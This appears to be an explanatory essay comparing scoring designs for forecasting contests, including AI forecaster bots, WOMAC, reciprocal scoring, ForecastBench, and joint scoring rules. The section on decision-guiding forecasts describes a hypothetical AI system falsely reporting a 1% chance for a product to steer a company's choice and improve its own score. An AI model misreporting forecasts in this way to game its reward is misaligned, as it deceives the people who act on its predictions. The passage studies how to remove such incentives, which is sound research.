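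A second theorem shows that the best forecaster is more likely to win when forecasts are scored against a less noisy estimate of the truth. In Aldous's simulated contests, which scored forecasts against outcomes, a contestant with errors of 5 percentage points won 77% of the time against one with errors of 10 points. If the forecasts were scored against the true probabilities, the better contestant would win every time.

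The honesty theorem is compatible with the proof that contests with fixed rules cannot be strictly truthful, because the theorem describes an equilibrium among forecasters who are uncertain about one another's reports, while the proof also covers rivals whose reports are known. For example, a forecaster who believes 80% and knows that its only rival will report 90% could report 89%. It would then win whenever the true probability was below 89.5%, whereas an honest report would win only when it was below 85%. Bots with public code and standard prompts may be easy for rivals to predict.

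The theorem also requires forecasters to start with no shared estimate or to put little weight on it. Ottaviani and Sørensen's contest scores forecasts against the true value, yet forecasters exaggerate because honest rivals cluster around a public estimate. As private information becomes much more precise than the public estimate, their formula for the contest weight approaches the honest weight, which agrees with the theorem. Srinivasan and colleagues consider a weak shared estimate realistic because forecasters reason about the details of each question. That is less convincing for bots that use similar models and read the same news.

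### What the WOMAC experiments can show

Srinivasan and colleagues tested the method on two past human competitions. They used 50 questions from the 2023 Astral Codex Ten contest, with the 1,683 people who had answered all of them, and 58 questions and 304 people from the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, a US government programme. They drew samples of between 5 and 40 questions, 150 times for each sample size. For each sample, they scored everyone by both methods and checked which score better predicted people's Brier scores on 10 other questions.

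WOMAC predicted later accuracy better in both datasets, but its advantage was smaller in the government competition and shrank as the number of questions grew. The results changed little when the researchers varied the share of peers in the average or reduced the contest to 100 people. This is good evidence that WOMAC finds skilled people with fewer questions.

The experiments cannot test whether contestants would forecast honestly under WOMAC, because the contestants expected the organisers to score them against outcomes. Srinivasan and colleagues acknowledge that WOMAC's complexity makes its incentives hard to analyse, and their theorem covers scoring against the truth, not against an average of peers' forecasts. They argue that contestants are unlikely to try to guess one another's forecasts, because WOMAC selects peers for their accuracy on real outcomes.

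That argument has a gap if the peers share information. Take the index example, in which the public estimate is 50, a forecaster's signal is 60 and its honest forecast is 55. The forecaster expects its peers' signals to average 55. But honest peers would move only halfway from the public estimate to their signals, so it expects their forecasts to average 52.5. A report of 52.5 therefore has the smallest expected distance from the peers' forecasts, and concern for reputation would encourage the same report. An organiser could reduce the problem by fitting a correction that moves the average further from the public estimate, much as an aggregator extremizes, but fitting it reliably takes more questions than the simple version does.

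### When most entrants share a model

WOMAC's theory assumes that forecasters' errors are independent given the true probability. If most bots run on closely related models, the average of their forecasts contains the errors they share, and a bot that avoids those errors looks inaccurate by comparison.

Suppose bots from one model family have a shared error with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points and individual errors of 5 points. A bot built on a different model has independent errors of 8 points. If the five best peers for each bot all come from the family, the expected scores are:

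| | Squared error against the true probability | Squared distance from the five peers |
|---|---|---|
| Bot from the family | 0.0125 | 0.0030 |
| Bot on a different model | 0.0064 | 0.0169 |

The different bot has about half the error of the others, yet WOMAC would rank it last. Selecting peers by accuracy helps only a little. The different bot cannot be its own peer, and even if it is one of the five peers for every other bot, the others still score about 0.0036 because four of their five peers share their errors.

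An ordinary Brier score does not have this problem, because outcomes do not depend on which models are popular. ELF and the exponential rule also compare forecasts with outcomes, so shared errors do not give the family an advantage on any one question. But a large family has more chances to win, and its forecasters tend to be lucky or unlucky together.

An organiser who wanted to use WOMAC for bots could ask developers to disclose their models, then choose each bot's peers from other model families. This would reduce the reward for errors shared within a family, though models from different companies also share some errors. Limiting entries would matter more than usual. If one of a bot's five peers is an exact copy entered by the same developer, the copy moves the peer average a fifth of the way toward the bot's forecast and cuts the bot's squared distance from that average by 36%.

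### Reciprocal scoring

Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters for predicting the forecasts of a separate group of skilled people, so it doesn't require outcomes. Karger, Monrad, Mellers and Tetlock proposed it in 2021 for questions that may never be resolvable, such as what would have happened under a different policy. In a test on questions that did resolve, they found that forecasts made under it were about as accurate as those made under a proper scoring rule.

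The method works if each group expects the other to look for the truth, which becomes the natural point of agreement. But it does not reward evidence that the other group lacks. In the index example, a forecaster who expects an honest group to average 52.5 should report 52.5. If the other group reasons the same way, its forecasts will average 51.25, and each further step of this reasoning moves the best report closer to the public estimate of 50. People who are unsure how others reason may stop before they reach 50, which would help explain the good result in the test.

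With AI forecasters, agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy. Two groups of bots that run on the same model could predict each other almost perfectly by giving that model's usual answer, even when it is wrong. Reciprocal scoring would then give them high marks even if none of the bots had done any research. WOMAC has at least some protection against this because it uses outcomes to determine which peers' forecasts to rely on.

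### How well scores recover the true ranking

A contest that rewards truthful probabilities can still rank forecasters badly, and the choice of score matters when they are close in skill. *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches* (2019) compares a perfect forecasting system with systems that contain small errors and counts how often each score ranks the perfect one higher. The log score did so more often than the Brier score when the errors were smallest, but the scores performed similarly when the errors were larger. This suggests a disadvantage of ELF, which cannot use the log score, and leading AI forecasters are now close enough for it to matter.

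Simulated worlds let researchers score forecasts directly against the true probabilities of events. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) tests 24 models this way, using the squared distance between the forecast and the true probability. On its mid-range questions, the models averaged about 0.14. Always reporting 50% would have scored better, at 0.075 or 0.096 depending on how the questions were weighted. Luck in the outcomes cannot explain that gap, although skill in simulated worlds may not carry over to real events.

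The benchmark also shows how the choice of questions can penalise a sensible forecaster. Suppose a type of event has a 30% chance on average, but the organiser selects events so that their true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Someone who always reports 50% then has an expected squared error of 1/12, or 0.083. A forecaster who doesn't know about the selection and sensibly reports 30% ranks lower, with an expected squared error of 0.083 + 0.2² = 0.123. An organiser who picks only questions that look uncertain risks a similar effect. Selecting on something forecasters can see, such as the topic or the time remaining, does not penalise them.

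ForecastBench's ranking also depends on the adjustment for difficulty. For questions without a market price, the institute estimates forecasters' skill and the questions' difficulty together. If A beats B by 0.02 on the questions they share, and B beats C by 0.01 on others, the institute infers that A would beat C by about 0.03. The longer the chain of comparisons, the less certain the estimate. Bastani and colleagues noted that GPT-4.5 was compared with the superforecasters only through other models. They also found that they needed about 50 days of a model's forecasts to estimate its performance reliably.

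A stable ranking may still measure the wrong thing. *Beyond Brier*, a preprint from Vaticinus Research, splits ForecastBench questions into halves and compares forecasters' results across them. Brier scores had a reliability of 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement between the halves, but a measure of how much weight each forecast deserved alongside the market price reached only 0.22. The preprint recommends publishing accuracy and contribution beyond the market price separately, and measuring contribution for groups of forecasters because individual estimates are too noisy.

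### Competition against self-fulfilling forecasts

All these designs assume that a forecast does not affect the event. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, study what happens when it does. Suppose publishing a forecast r of a bank run makes the chance of a run 10% + 0.8r, because worried customers withdraw their money. A forecast of 50% is self-consistent, since it makes the chance 50%, but its expected Brier score is 0.25 (lower is better). Forecasts of 0% and 100% make the chance 10% and 90%, so neither is self-consistent, yet both have an expected score of 0.10. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, but here it would reward the forecaster for making a bank run very likely or very unlikely with a forecast that doesn't match the resulting chance.

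A similar problem arises when forecasts guide a decision. Suppose a company asks an AI system how likely two products are to succeed, and the system believes the chances are 60% for A and 5% for B. The company can score only the forecast for the product it launches. An honest forecast has an expected Brier score of 0.24 for A and 0.0475 for B, where lower is better. The system can therefore improve its expected score by claiming that A has a 1% chance, so that the company launches B and never learns that the forecast for A was false.

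*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) removes this incentive by making two or more systems compete. Each system's reward is its own score minus its rival's, so the rewards sum to zero. If both systems have the same information, an event that is easier to predict raises their scores equally and leaves their rewards unchanged. A system that misreports its forecast for A gains nothing if the company launches B, and loses to an honest rival if the company launches A. In reply to a reader of *Safe predictive agents with joint scoring rules*, Hudson explains that the incentive to make the world less predictable cancels out in the same way.

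Hudson proves that only a zero-sum arrangement has this effect. In toy-environment experiments, training on a zero-sum reward made systems more accurate and led to better decisions, and it could remove manipulative behaviour they had already learned. The cancellation is less reliable when the systems have different information. If one system has more information about B than its rival, it has an advantage if the company launches B, so it again has an incentive to steer the decision.

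Competition is useful here because each system's reward is the difference between its score and the other's, which gives it an incentive to report truthfully, as the peer score does. Awarding a prize only to the higher-scoring system would bring back the incentives to exaggerate and hedge.

### Comparing the designs

Combining designs can address more of the problems than any single design. For example, an organiser could hide forecasts until the deadline, pay according to a proper score and limit each developer to one paid entry. The table describes each design used alone.

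| Design | Exaggeration | Strategic hedging | Copying | Multiple entries | Real contests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total score wins | Can reward it | Can reward it | Copiers can rank high | Give extra chances | Yes, widely |
| Payment proportional to a proper score | Prevents it | Prevents it | Pays copiers | Pays for each entry | Rare outside laboratories |
| Squared peer totals | Small incentive on independent questions | Small incentive, mainly for a dominant leader | Pays for copying a good visible crowd | Raise the total prize | Yes, Metaculus |
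| ELF, single draw | Prevents it | Prevents it | Gives copiers a fair chance | Give extra chances | None known |
| ELF, most lottery wins | Prevents it on independent questions | Prevents it on independent questions | Gives copiers a fair chance | Give extra chances | None known |
| Exponential rule | Limits it on independent questions | Limits it on independent questions | Gives copiers a fair chance | Give extra chances | None known |
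| WOMAC | Unproven | Unproven, and may reward moving toward peers | Can reward resembling the best peers | Can distort the peers' average | Tested only on past data |
| Reciprocal scoring | Discourages it if peers are honest | Can reward moving toward the other group | Rewards matching the other group | Can distort the target if one developer is in both groups | Yes, for questions hard to resolve |
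| Joint scoring rules | Prevent it if the reward is the score difference | Prevent it if the reward is the score difference | A copier ties with its rival | One developer on both sides removes the competition | Toy experiments only |
| Hidden forecasts | No effect | Makes rivals harder to predict | Prevents copying of rivals but not of outside markets | No effect | Yes, Metaculus and Foresight Arena |
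| Alpha Score | Depends on how the organiser awards prizes | Depends on how the organiser awards prizes | Gives exact copies of the market zero | Depends on how the organiser awards prizes | Yes, Foresight Arena |
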